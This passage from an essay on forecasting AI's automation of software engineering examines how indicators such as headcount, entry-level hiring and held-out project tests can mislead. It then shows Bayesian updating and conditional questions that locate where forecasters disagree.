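| Entry-level hiring halved | Either | Yes | No (yes if counted by title) | Yes |

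Several of these questions give false positives when used to test whether the profession has been automated. AI's share of code reaches 90% in two worlds where engineers still have plenty to do. Headcount and entry-level hiring both halve in the recession, although AI has taken over nothing new. When job titles change, counting people by title would produce three apparent signs of automation at once, which the rule about counting them by their work prevents.

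False negatives are just as easy to produce. A company might run on AI alone but keep one engineer because its insurer requires it, making the answer to the question about firms no. Agents might fail the held-out projects because the organisers gave them too little access to the clients' systems. The headcount question would miss a slow decline almost entirely, because a profession that only stops hiring beginners takes many years to halve. The question about entry-level hiring would show such a decline in its first year, though it can't separate the effects of AI from those of remote work or offshoring.

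Together, the answers are much more informative. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will automate the profession by 2028. If it does, headcount will certainly halve. If it doesn't, there is still a 10% chance that headcount will halve for some other reason. On learning that headcount has halved, the forecaster should raise the probability of automation to

0.2 × 1 ÷ (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 71%.

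Suppose AI passes the test on held-out projects 95% of the time if it has automated the profession and 5% of the time if it hasn't. A pass then raises the probability of automation from 71% to 98%, while a failure lowers it to 12% and makes a recession or another cause the more likely explanation.

The forecaster can also ask the same questions for 2030 and 2035, to distinguish errors about the date from errors about the outcome. Someone in 1900 could have correctly predicted that elevator operators would disappear but been wrong about when. Redwood Research drew a similar distinction when it judged that AI would take 9 to 15 months, instead of Amodei's three to six, to write 90% of code.

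Conditional questions can show more exactly where forecasters disagree, for example, "If AI passes the held-out projects test by 2028, will headcount have halved by 2032?" People who doubt P1 can still answer, because the question is cancelled if AI fails the test. Laurie Voss, who expects agents to take over software production and demand for software to keep growing, should give a low probability, while someone who shares Mostaque's view should give a high one. If the two agree on the test but not on the headcount, they disagree about customers, employers or the tasks that remain, and another benchmark result won't settle that.
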